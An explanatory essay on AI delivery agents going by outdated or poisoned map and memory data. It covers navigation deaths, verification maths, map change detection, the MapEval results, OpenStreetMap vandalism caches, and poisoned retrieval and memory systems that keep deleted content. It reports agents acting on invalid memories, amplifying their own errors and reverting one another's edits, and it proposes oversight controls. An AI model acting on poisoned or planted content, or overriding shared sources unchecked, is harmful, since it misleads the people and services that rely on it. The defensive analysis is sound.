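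In August 2025, a car carrying nine members of a family got stuck on a damaged bridge in Rajasthan, India, and the Banas river swept it away. Lokmat Times' *Rajasthan* (2025) reports that police near the river had advised the family not to cross because the current was strong. The driver then followed Google Maps to another crossing. Five people survived. NDTV's *3 Killed As Family Van Swept Away In River Following Google Maps* reports that police counted four dead, including a child whose body rescuers had not yet found.

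A police superintendent quoted by NDTV said the crossing had been closed for a few months, while Godha (2025), in *Rajasthan Tragedy*, gives three years. Either period was long enough for a correction to reach the map. The police had warned about the current, so the warning also applied to the next crossing. An agent that receives such a warning should raise its estimate of p for every bridge on the river before it looks for another way across.

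All these drivers were people using a navigation app. The accidents show how much harm an outdated route can do, but not how often an AI agent would cause such an accident.

### What counts as an independent check

A check is useful only if it could reveal an error in the entry. Suppose p is 5% and the agent consults a second website that copies its data from the map. The website will show the bridge as open whether or not it is, so p stays at 5%. If the agent instead phones a source that misses one closure in 20 and is told the bridge is open, p falls to about 0.26%.

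When lives are at stake, 0.26% is above the 0.02% threshold, so the agent should check again in another way. A second check that errs independently and gives the same answer would bring p down to about 0.013%, which is low enough to cross. Two such checks together miss only one closure in 400. If both are available, checking is better than the detour until p is just over 20%, compared with 1.9% for one check. This doesn't work if the two checks share a source, such as a council clerk and a council website that both rely on the same list.

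A person on the spot can see whether the road is passable, but they need to say when they looked and whether they mean this bridge or the river in general.

**The responsible authority** knows about closures that nobody can see from the road, but some roads have no such authority. The bridge in Hickory was on a private road, and WCNC Charlotte reports that the county and the state transport department both said they had no authority to fix it. A search of the department's closure list might well have found nothing. If the agent doesn't know who is responsible for a bridge, the lack of a closure notice is very weak evidence that the bridge is passable.

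A live feed lets software check an entry automatically. Google has announced a partnership in which India's national highway authority will share closures and repairs in near real time. A highway authority's feed doesn't cover private roads or village bridges, so the agent needs a list of the roads each feed includes. It also needs to know when the feed last sent anything, because a broken feed can look the same as a day without closures.

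**A sensor** can be a camera at the bridge or the GPS units in the company's vans. If three vans have crossed Mill Bridge in the past hour, it was almost certainly open to them. If ten of the company's vans usually cross each day and none has crossed since yesterday, the agent has a reason to call, even though nobody has reported a problem.

Another map can also help if its publisher collects its own data. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots of the road in Hickory, and MapQuest showed a gap at the bridge while Google Maps did not. The station published the comparison almost a year after the accident, so MapQuest may not have shown the gap that night. But an agent can query a second map in less than a second, and a disagreement between the two is a good reason to make the phone call.

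### How self-driving vehicles compare the map with the road

Many self-driving vehicles carry a high-definition map, which records features such as lane boundaries and crosswalks to within centimetres. The vehicle can compare this map with what its cameras and laser scanners detect. Researchers call this map change detection.

*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) presents the first public collection of real changes for a task in which software decides, at regular intervals along a drive, whether the map still matches the road. The collection contains 1,043 drives in six North American cities, averaging 54 seconds each, and more than 200 of them pass a place where the map was out of date.

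Real changes are rare, so Lambert and Hays trained their software on correct maps they had deliberately altered, and saved the real changes for testing. The software could also detect real changes, but it performed considerably worse on them. The detector trained on invented map vandalism similarly performed worse when applied to new towns.

To find out how rare changes are, Lambert and Hays divided the cities into squares 30 metres wide. In Pittsburgh, lanes or crosswalks changed in about 7 of every 1,000 squares within five months, compared with 0.7 of every 1,000 in Palo Alto. At any given moment, a vehicle had about a one in 18,000 chance of being in a square that no longer matched its map.

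At such a low rate, a detector that found every change but also raised a false alarm in one of every 1,000 unchanged squares would produce about 95% false alarms. If the squares are independent, a 10-kilometre drive would still have about a 1.8% chance of including a real change, so the vehicle can't ignore the alarms.

Newer systems build a map while they drive and compare it with the stored one. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, describe how this works:

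1. The vehicle uses satellite positioning to fetch the nearby part of the stored map.
2. A neural network receives the stored features together with the camera images and gives each feature a confidence score. A lane line that the cameras also detect gets a high score, and one that is no longer there gets a much lower score.
3. The software sorts the features into matched, outdated and newly observed. It uses only the matched ones to work out exactly where the vehicle is.
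4. A cloud service later combines observations from many drives and updates the shared map, giving more weight to precise measurements.

In a simplified version of the last step, each position has a weight of 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the map gives a lane line's position to within 10 centimetres, and a new drive places the line 30 centimetres away, to within 20 centimetres. The combined estimate moves 6 centimetres towards the new position. Four drives with that result would move it a total of 15 centimetres. The vehicle can therefore react to a change immediately, while one poor measurement has only a small effect on the map other vehicles use.

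*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem. *SceneEdited* (2025) points out that detecting a difference isn't enough to correct a map, because detections from camera images can be noisy, imprecise or misaligned with the map.

Map change detection would be of limited help with Mill Bridge. Lambert and Hays focused on permanent changes and proposed leaving temporary closures to the software that recognises cones and barriers. In Hickory there were no barriers to recognise. A camera that detects a barrier 50 metres ahead may prevent a crash, but by then the van has made most of the wasted trip. The phone call can prevent that trip because it comes before the van leaves.

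### Do language models notice when information is missing?

An agent can't decide to check if it doesn't notice that it lacks information. *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) has 300 text questions, including 20 that can't be answered from the supplied map information. One of these asks which road to take between two districts of Warsaw to avoid flooded roads in heavy rain.

| Model | All 300 questions | The 20 unanswerable questions |
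|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same overall score, but Gemini recognised 17 of the 20 unanswerable questions and Claude only 8. A builder who compared only overall accuracy would have missed this difference, which matters most in a case like the flooded bridge. With only 20 questions, the percentages are rough, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it was multiple choice and always listed the correct response.

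Newer models can still fail to look for information they need, as they did in the BlindToChange tests, so it is risky to rely only on the model to decide when to check.

Ordinary software can enforce the decision instead. The program that dispatches the vans can reject any route over a listed bridge unless the request includes a record of a check, with its source, time and result. A language model may still read the council's notice and choose the route. The program should also require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone, such as destroying a parcel that the agent has marked as undeliverable.

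Subramanian and Jain propose several controls of this kind for mapping systems that use language models. One rejects data that is too old, another requires the model to call a routing program instead of describing a route itself, and a third makes the system refuse when it has too little data. They found no field-tested evaluation of the last two in a working system, and they label the age limit as untested too. Of the ten controls in their plan, only two build on established practice in geography, and neither of those concerns outdated maps. They reviewed 52 sources and don't claim to be exhaustive, so somebody may have tested such controls elsewhere. Builders who adopt them should still plan to measure whether they work.

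An age limit needs care because facts change at different rates. A better rule is to limit the chance of error, with a lower limit when an error would do more harm.

### Would constant checking make the agent useless?

An agent that checked every entry would be too slow to use. Suppose a company makes 200 deliveries a day and each route depends on ten entries. Checking all 2,000 entries at two minutes each would take 67 hours. Checking also uses tokens, and agents in the shopping tests used more of them after a warning about planted content. If the agent keeps asking dispatchers to confirm routes that turn out to be fine, the dispatchers may start approving routes without reading them.

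The usual reply is that the agent can ration its checks according to what is at stake. If 95% of the entries fall below the threshold for checking, checking takes 200 minutes instead of 67 hours. Subramanian and Jain similarly recommend that models rely on routing programs by default when the stakes are high and answer more freely in exploratory work. The flood-response assistant in their example suggests routes and states its uncertainty, but doesn't make the decisions itself.

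Sharing the results reduces the time spent on checks even further. If 20 vans will use Mill Bridge this morning, a two-minute call takes 0.1 minutes per van, and the threshold for checking falls from 2.6% to about 0.13%. But the result goes out of date. A call at seven in the morning is good evidence at eight on a dry day, but not during a flood.

Rationing can still go wrong if the agent underestimates p. Suppose one in 10,000 bridges that a map shows as open has in fact collapsed. When a death is possible, checking only becomes worthwhile at one in 5,000, so the agent would send the van without calling. But suppose a resident has reported a collapse and nobody has dealt with the report yet. If residents report half of all collapses and falsely report one sound bridge in 1,000, the report multiplies the odds of a collapse by 500, and p rises to about 4.8%.

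When the check is a single phone call that can miss a closure, 4.8% is high enough to justify the detour. But the agent can make that choice only if it can see unreviewed reports. If a map has a public list of reported errors, builders who use it should have the agent read both and treat an open report about a bridge as a reason to check, even if the map entry looks sound.

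## Correcting every copy and controlling what agents write back

Even after someone corrects the entry for Mill Bridge, the delivery agent may keep reading the old one. Map images, search indexes, caches and summaries are derived copies, which software computes from a source and stores separately. A correction to the source doesn't automatically reach them.

### Defaced map images after the 2024 attacks

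On 10 April 2024, vandals used three accounts to make 1,737 changes to OpenStreetMap in 46 changesets. They gave streets offensive names and replaced the nodes of existing roads with nodes from all over the world, which drew long white lines across the map. According to the forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)*, the attack began at 2:00 UTC. A mapper started the revert an hour later and finished it in 25 minutes, apart from a few broken relations. Some users reportedly still saw the vandalism about a week later.

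The website doesn't draw its map directly from the main database. It shows tiles, which are small square images, and a correction reaches them in stages:

1. Rendering servers, which draw the tiles, copy each edit into their own databases.
2. Software marks the tiles in the edited area as out of date, and a server redraws them. It redraws close-up views on request and wide views once a day.
3. A content delivery network, which stores copies of the tiles on computers closer to users, fetches a new tile when its old copy expires.
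4. The user's browser does the same with its own copy.

As a contributor to the same thread explained, a revert triggers new tiles only in the way that any other edit does.

In 2024, corrections stalled at several of these stages. The second attack, on 16 May, lasted from 22:34 to 22:37, and a moderator's revert at 22:49 took 12 seconds. But some rendering servers needed six hours to process the edits and reverts, and according to the thread, their databases contained a mixture of both in the meantime. After another attack in June, a user reported in the thread that reverts had repeatedly failed to get some tiles redrawn.

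The delivery network added further delays. Spiekerooger (2024) confirmed in *Dirty tiles cached for 7 days* that overloaded servers sent it old tiles and a software fault let it keep them for far too long. A user in the forum discussion *I was wondering, is there a way to prevent such large scale* described a tile that was clean at one web address and defaced at another on 13 April. The defaced copy wasn't due to expire until 17 April.

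After the first attack, an administrator told the network to reject all tiles from before 5:00 UTC on 10 April and fetch new ones. But an overloaded server could still return another old tile. Clearing a cache therefore works only if the copy it refills from is already clean.

OSM's volunteers had met the problem before. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group/DWG Activity Report Q3 2023* says that vandalised images had outlasted the vandalised data that year, but that technical changes had since made this much less of an issue. After the second attack in 2024, *Ideas for combating vandalism* (Hughes, 2024) proposed a further software change to limit the disruption. The software's developers did not accept it, according to the minutes in *Operations Meeting* (Kazazi, 2024). The June attack came two weeks later. Mappers reverted it within a few hours, but users reported defaced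 images for many days, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Working Group Minutes/EWG 2024-06-21* (2024).

In the Foundation's board minutes for June, Kazazi (2024) records that volunteers also made recovery harder by adding their own corrections on top of the vandalism, and that it is better to roll back all the bad edits in one operation.

An agent that read the April map as an image could have seen false roads for days, while one that queried the main database would mostly have been safe after an hour and a half. A private copy can stay wrong for much longer. In June 2024, a mapper knew of a third-party map that still showed vandalism from the 2023 attacks in Israel because its operator had built it from a bad snapshot and never updated it.

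### Withdrawn documents that agents can still retrieve

A retrieval corpus has similar stages. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical chain from documents to passages, embeddings, an index and a cache. If the council withdraws a mistaken notice that Mill Bridge is open, a passage from the notice may still be in the index, and an answer based on it may still be in the cache.

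Eric (2026), a blogger, demonstrated this on a small scale in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"). The approved policy allowed refunds for 30 days, but an unreviewed version allowing 180 days then entered the search collection. After Eric withdrew the false version without rebuilding the collection, all five test queries still retrieved it, and none did after a rebuild. In all 20 runs, the search returned the single best match from a collection with one policy in it, so the experiment shows how the fault works but not how common it is.

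Larger tests show that ready-made memory systems have the same weakness. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or replaced sources and then checked the summaries, saved results and learned procedures that depended on them. Six systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agent's later actions used invalid information.

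*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that text left behind after a deletion can affect an agent's answers. The study compared pairs of agents. One agent received an invented secret, stored it, and summarised its memory before the researchers deleted the original record. The other never received the secret. A single direct question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second. Recovery was easy because the summary repeated the original records word for word. But when only the separate parts of a secret survived, three small models still reassembled it in 62–99% of cases.

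*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested deletion on memories that language models had written. After ordinary deletion, someone with access to all the stored files could recover 70 of 71 secrets. When the researchers made only the original messages permanently unreadable, 67 were still recoverable, so most of the secrets had survived in text that the model wrote. They also found that Mem0 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

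Even a perfect rebuild leaves the language model's weights unchanged. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether three offline models could identify 161 well-known articles as retracted. The models misclassified 82–88% of them as not retracted. If a model learned a false claim in training, it may repeat that claim once the document is deleted. It is safer to replace the document with a short notice that states that it was withdrawn and gives the correct value, if known.

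### A clean-up procedure

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software identify the affected copies, invalidate and remove them, and rebuild from valid sources. Together with the other research, this advice suggests five steps for handling a false notice about Mill Bridge.

1. **Record what each item came from.** This has to happen when the software creates the item. Ameur and colleagues treat everything in the model's prompt as a source of whatever the model then writes. This links some items to notices that had no effect on them, but it doesn't require anyone to guess which notices the model used.
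2. **Withdraw everything affected before repairing anything.** The software follows the links from the notice to its passages, cached answers, summaries and saved routes, and blocks them all. If it repaired them one at a time, agents could keep reading the others and copying the error into new notes.
3. **Rebuild from the remaining sources, in order.** A summary of other summaries has to wait until they are clean. Some items will have too little support left to rebuild.
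4. **Confirm by query.** The builder asks about the bridge in several ways and reads the retrieved text as well as the answers. An answer can be right by luck while the false notice is still in the index. The test should cover every cache and backup server, since one can be clean while another is not.
5. **Review the actions already taken.** The agent's log should show which version of which entry each action relied on. A dispatcher can then recall vans, correct delivery times and contact customers whom the agent misinformed.

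Zhao and colleagues tested the second and third steps. When the system blocked the affected items first, the share still in use fell to 0%, which follows from the design if the records of influence are complete. Restoring useful items was harder. After deletions in one benchmark, the system rebuilt and approved 22.4% of the items it considered for repair, and trying every possible repair raised this only to 24.6%. After corrections, which supplied a replacement source, it restored 45.1%.

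Without records of which entries were derived from which, a builder has to search for leftovers of a false entry, and the search can miss many. *MemCut* (2026) tested facts that could also be inferred from remarks scattered through long conversations. Deleting the original statement left 85–99% of the facts recoverable, and a search-based clean-up still left 48–86%, although ten well-chosen deletions could have removed all the marked evidence for any one fact. Copies of a single false notice should be easier to find, but a search could also miss notes that state its consequences in other words.

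Deleting an outdated value also doesn't give an agent the new one. In a *MemShift* (2026) test, Mem0 answered only 25.0–30.8% of the affected questions correctly after researchers deleted its outdated memories.

### Withdrawing conclusions when their support goes

The second step of the clean-up is an old idea in AI. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for each belief. When a belief loses its support, the system also withdraws whatever depended on it. The delivery agent might store this chain:

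1. A council notice says that Mill Bridge has reopened.
2. Because of the notice, the agent concludes that a van can reach the north bank in 20 minutes.
3. Because of that travel time, the agent promises a customer delivery by nine.

If the council withdraws the notice, the second statement loses its only support, and so does the third statement, the promise. The system then labels both as no longer believed. If a driver's report from this morning had also supported the travel time, both statements would stay. If the council confirms the notice after all, the system can restore the conclusions without working them out again.

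Doyle's system received its reasons in a formal notation. *PACMI* points out that in agent memory, a language model has to infer the links from ordinary sentences, and that withdrawn statements should be marked rather than deleted. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that the memory should record any checks left unfinished after a change so that a later repair can complete them.

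A modern version is Tether, which Wang, Wu and colleagues tested in long simulated chats about publishing software (*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, 2026). In one chat, a library passed a security check because it used a certain AI model, and that model had passed because of a valid signing key. Much later, a notice announced that the key was no longer valid but didn't mention the library. The user then asked the agent to publish the library. Agents whose memory stored facts separately published 62% of the items whose support had failed in this way. Tether recorded what each successful check depended on and treated the result as unknown once any of those dependencies failed. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of such items.

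Tether depended on the links being recorded. When the links appeared in a different session from the checks, Tether missed some of them, and the share rose to 9.4–22.1%. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but led to 32% more checks. A delivery agent with poor records may still do better to discard all saved routes in a district.

### Why summaries break the chain

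A passage from a single document is easy to delete along with that document, but a weekly summary of road notices may combine a hundred documents in new words. If nobody recorded which ones it used, the software can't determine whether a false notice affected it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that summaries that discard detail have often destroyed the links a clean-up needs to follow.

Even with complete records, the more sources a summary has, the more likely it is to include a bad one. If 1% of sources are bad, at random, a summary based on f sources has about a 0.99^f chance of containing none of them, which is 96% for four sources and 37% for a hundred. Ameur and colleagues measured this effect with a model that summarised whole conversations while also reading earlier summaries. Withdrawing 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the memories. When the model wrote from only four messages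 at a time, the same withdrawal removed 3.8%, and the model's answers were also better.

The delivery agent should therefore store a separate note for each road notice and produce a weekly summary only when someone asks for it. If it has to store summaries, it can list each summary's sources and, when a source is withdrawn, regenerate the summary from the rest, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes. *Lightfoot* (2026), a document search system, goes further and never lets a model combine several passages into one stored fact, so deleting a document leaves the same facts in the store as if the document had never been there. The system also clears its caches and invalidates any topic summaries that covered the document.

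*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) suggests keeping summaries that still have at least one valid source. This works for a single fact that two notices support, but it is risky for a longer summary, which may contain a sentence that came only from the false notice. Such a summary should stay out of use until the software has rewritten it.

Ameur and colleagues also offer a way to make copies unreadable without finding them. Their software encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one message's key locks everything derived from it, including old backups. None of the 71 secrets could be recovered. This method suits private information better than poisoned entries, because an investigator may need to read the false notice to find out what it caused.

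### When Wikipedia's bots undo each other's edits

An agent that can edit a shared source may introduce errors or undo another agent's work. Wikipedia has long used bots, which are programs that edit automatically. The 2017 study *Even Good Bots Fight* counted how often bots on several language editions reverted each other between 2001 and 2010. It concluded that even well-meaning bots could end up in continuous disagreement.

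Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis but also looked at why the bots had made the edits. They sorted the reverts by their attached comments and found that the overwhelming majority were routine work and often cooperative.

Their clearest example is from March 2013, after the period covered by the first study, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Those bots had maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Addbot removed the links from the articles because Wikidata now stored them centrally. Its operator had described the task in advance and obtained approval from Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group.

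A builder who counts mutual reverts to find disputes should treat edits by bots separately and read their comments. Two bots can have a real conflict if their instructions are opposed. For example, one company's agent might remove the access=no tag from Mill Bridge because its vans have crossed, while another's restores it because of the "private" sign. The two agents could keep reverting each other indefinitely, so an agent should leave a reverted edit alone and pass the disagreement to a person.

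### AI-assisted mapping in Japan

Rapid is an OpenStreetMap editor that suggests roads and buildings that software has detected in satellite images. Mappers accept or correct the suggestions. Seto reports that in Japan, the review tool OSMCha flagged 59% of the changesets made with Rapid in 2023 and 16% in 2025.

A flag doesn't mean an edit is wrong. OSMCha marks a changeset as a possible import, for example, if new objects make up more than 70% of its edits. A mapper who correctly adds 50 missing buildings would trigger this rule, while one who accepts a single nonexistent building among other small edits might not. One of Japan's most active accounts had 96.5% of its changesets flagged, apparently because somebody used it only for imports.

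Seto suggests that early users of Rapid uploaded large batches and that later users checked the suggestions more carefully. That is plausible, but smaller batches would produce fewer flags even if the suggestions were no more accurate. The changes to OSMCha's rules, which explain most of the fall across all editors, may have contributed too. Finding out whether the edits had improved would require comparing a sample with the actual roads and buildings. The numbers are also small, with 2,558 Rapid changesets in 2023 and roughly 1,700 a year afterwards.

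### How an agent's error can return as confirmation

Suppose a delivery agent misreads a notice and writes "Mill Bridge is open" in a memory it shares with other agents. Two of them read the note and write similar ones. The first agent later finds three notes that agree and becomes more confident, although all three come from its own mistake.

The three notes should count as one source, like the travel websites that copied one original. The same loop can occur with a public map if an agent edits the entry and other agents then cite the map.

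Experiments support the separate parts of this loop. The memory system LangMem stored claims that a model had added from its own training, and several models treated repeated reports as confirmation. Ameur and colleagues note that memory systems show old memories to the model when it writes new ones, so an error can spread. Saleh and colleagues warn that an agent can also work out a deleted fact from what remains and write it back into memory. They tested a filter that blocks this, but it recognises only exact copies of the deleted text. These findings make the loop likely, but they don't show how often it happens on a public map or wiki.

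AI edits would be difficult to measure on OpenStreetMap (OSM). Tockner explains in *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap* (2026) that mappers have no consistent way to label them. Buildings drawn by people and by AI are also so similar in shape that it's often impossible to tell them apart from the data alone.

### Controlling what agents write

The simplest protection is to label each entry an agent writes with the agent's name, the model, the original source, and whether the agent observed the fact or copied it. Software can then trace the three notes about Mill Bridge to one misread notice and count them once. This works well in a company's own memory, where the software can reject unlabelled entries. On a public map, it depends on everyone else's agents labelling their entries too.

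Permission to read should also be separate from permission to write. The agent that plans routes doesn't need to edit the map, so a planted instruction that misleads it should not be able to change the map as well. A second program can receive and check proposed changes. Tether lets its memory record that an item passed a check only if the checking tool returned that result, never because a model inferred it. Similarly, the delivery company's program could record a crossing only when a van's GPS shows one.

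Wikipedia has long required approval for bots. Under the English edition's rules, as Geiger and Halfaker described them in 2017, a bot could edit articles only after the approvals group had approved it for a specific task. Its operator had to answer complaints, and any administrator could block the bot temporarily.

OpenStreetMap (OSM) has guidelines for imports and automated edits, and its moderators enforce them. In mid-2026, Fitzpatrick blocked an account that had apparently not followed the import guidelines (*OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*). The user had posted about the project in the forum, but Fitzpatrick wrote that "walls of AI text" did not count as communicating with other mappers, and asked where the data came from. An agent's operator should be ready to answer such questions personally.

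Edit limits reduce the damage when an agent goes wrong. OSM's hourly limit for new users is far too high for a delivery agent, which rarely needs to change more than a few entries a day. The builder can set a limit of 20 a day, for example, and have the agent stop if anyone reverts one of its edits. Giving each batch of edits a common label also lets someone undo the whole batch in one operation.

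People can review every edit when there are few, and a random sample when there are many. Mappers in Japan already ask each other for reviews, and OSMCha recorded 8,600 such requests in 2025, up from 3,151 in 2022. If 2% of an agent's edits are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Sampling can show that an agent is unreliable, but it will miss most individual errors, so a person should approve every edit that reopens a closed road.
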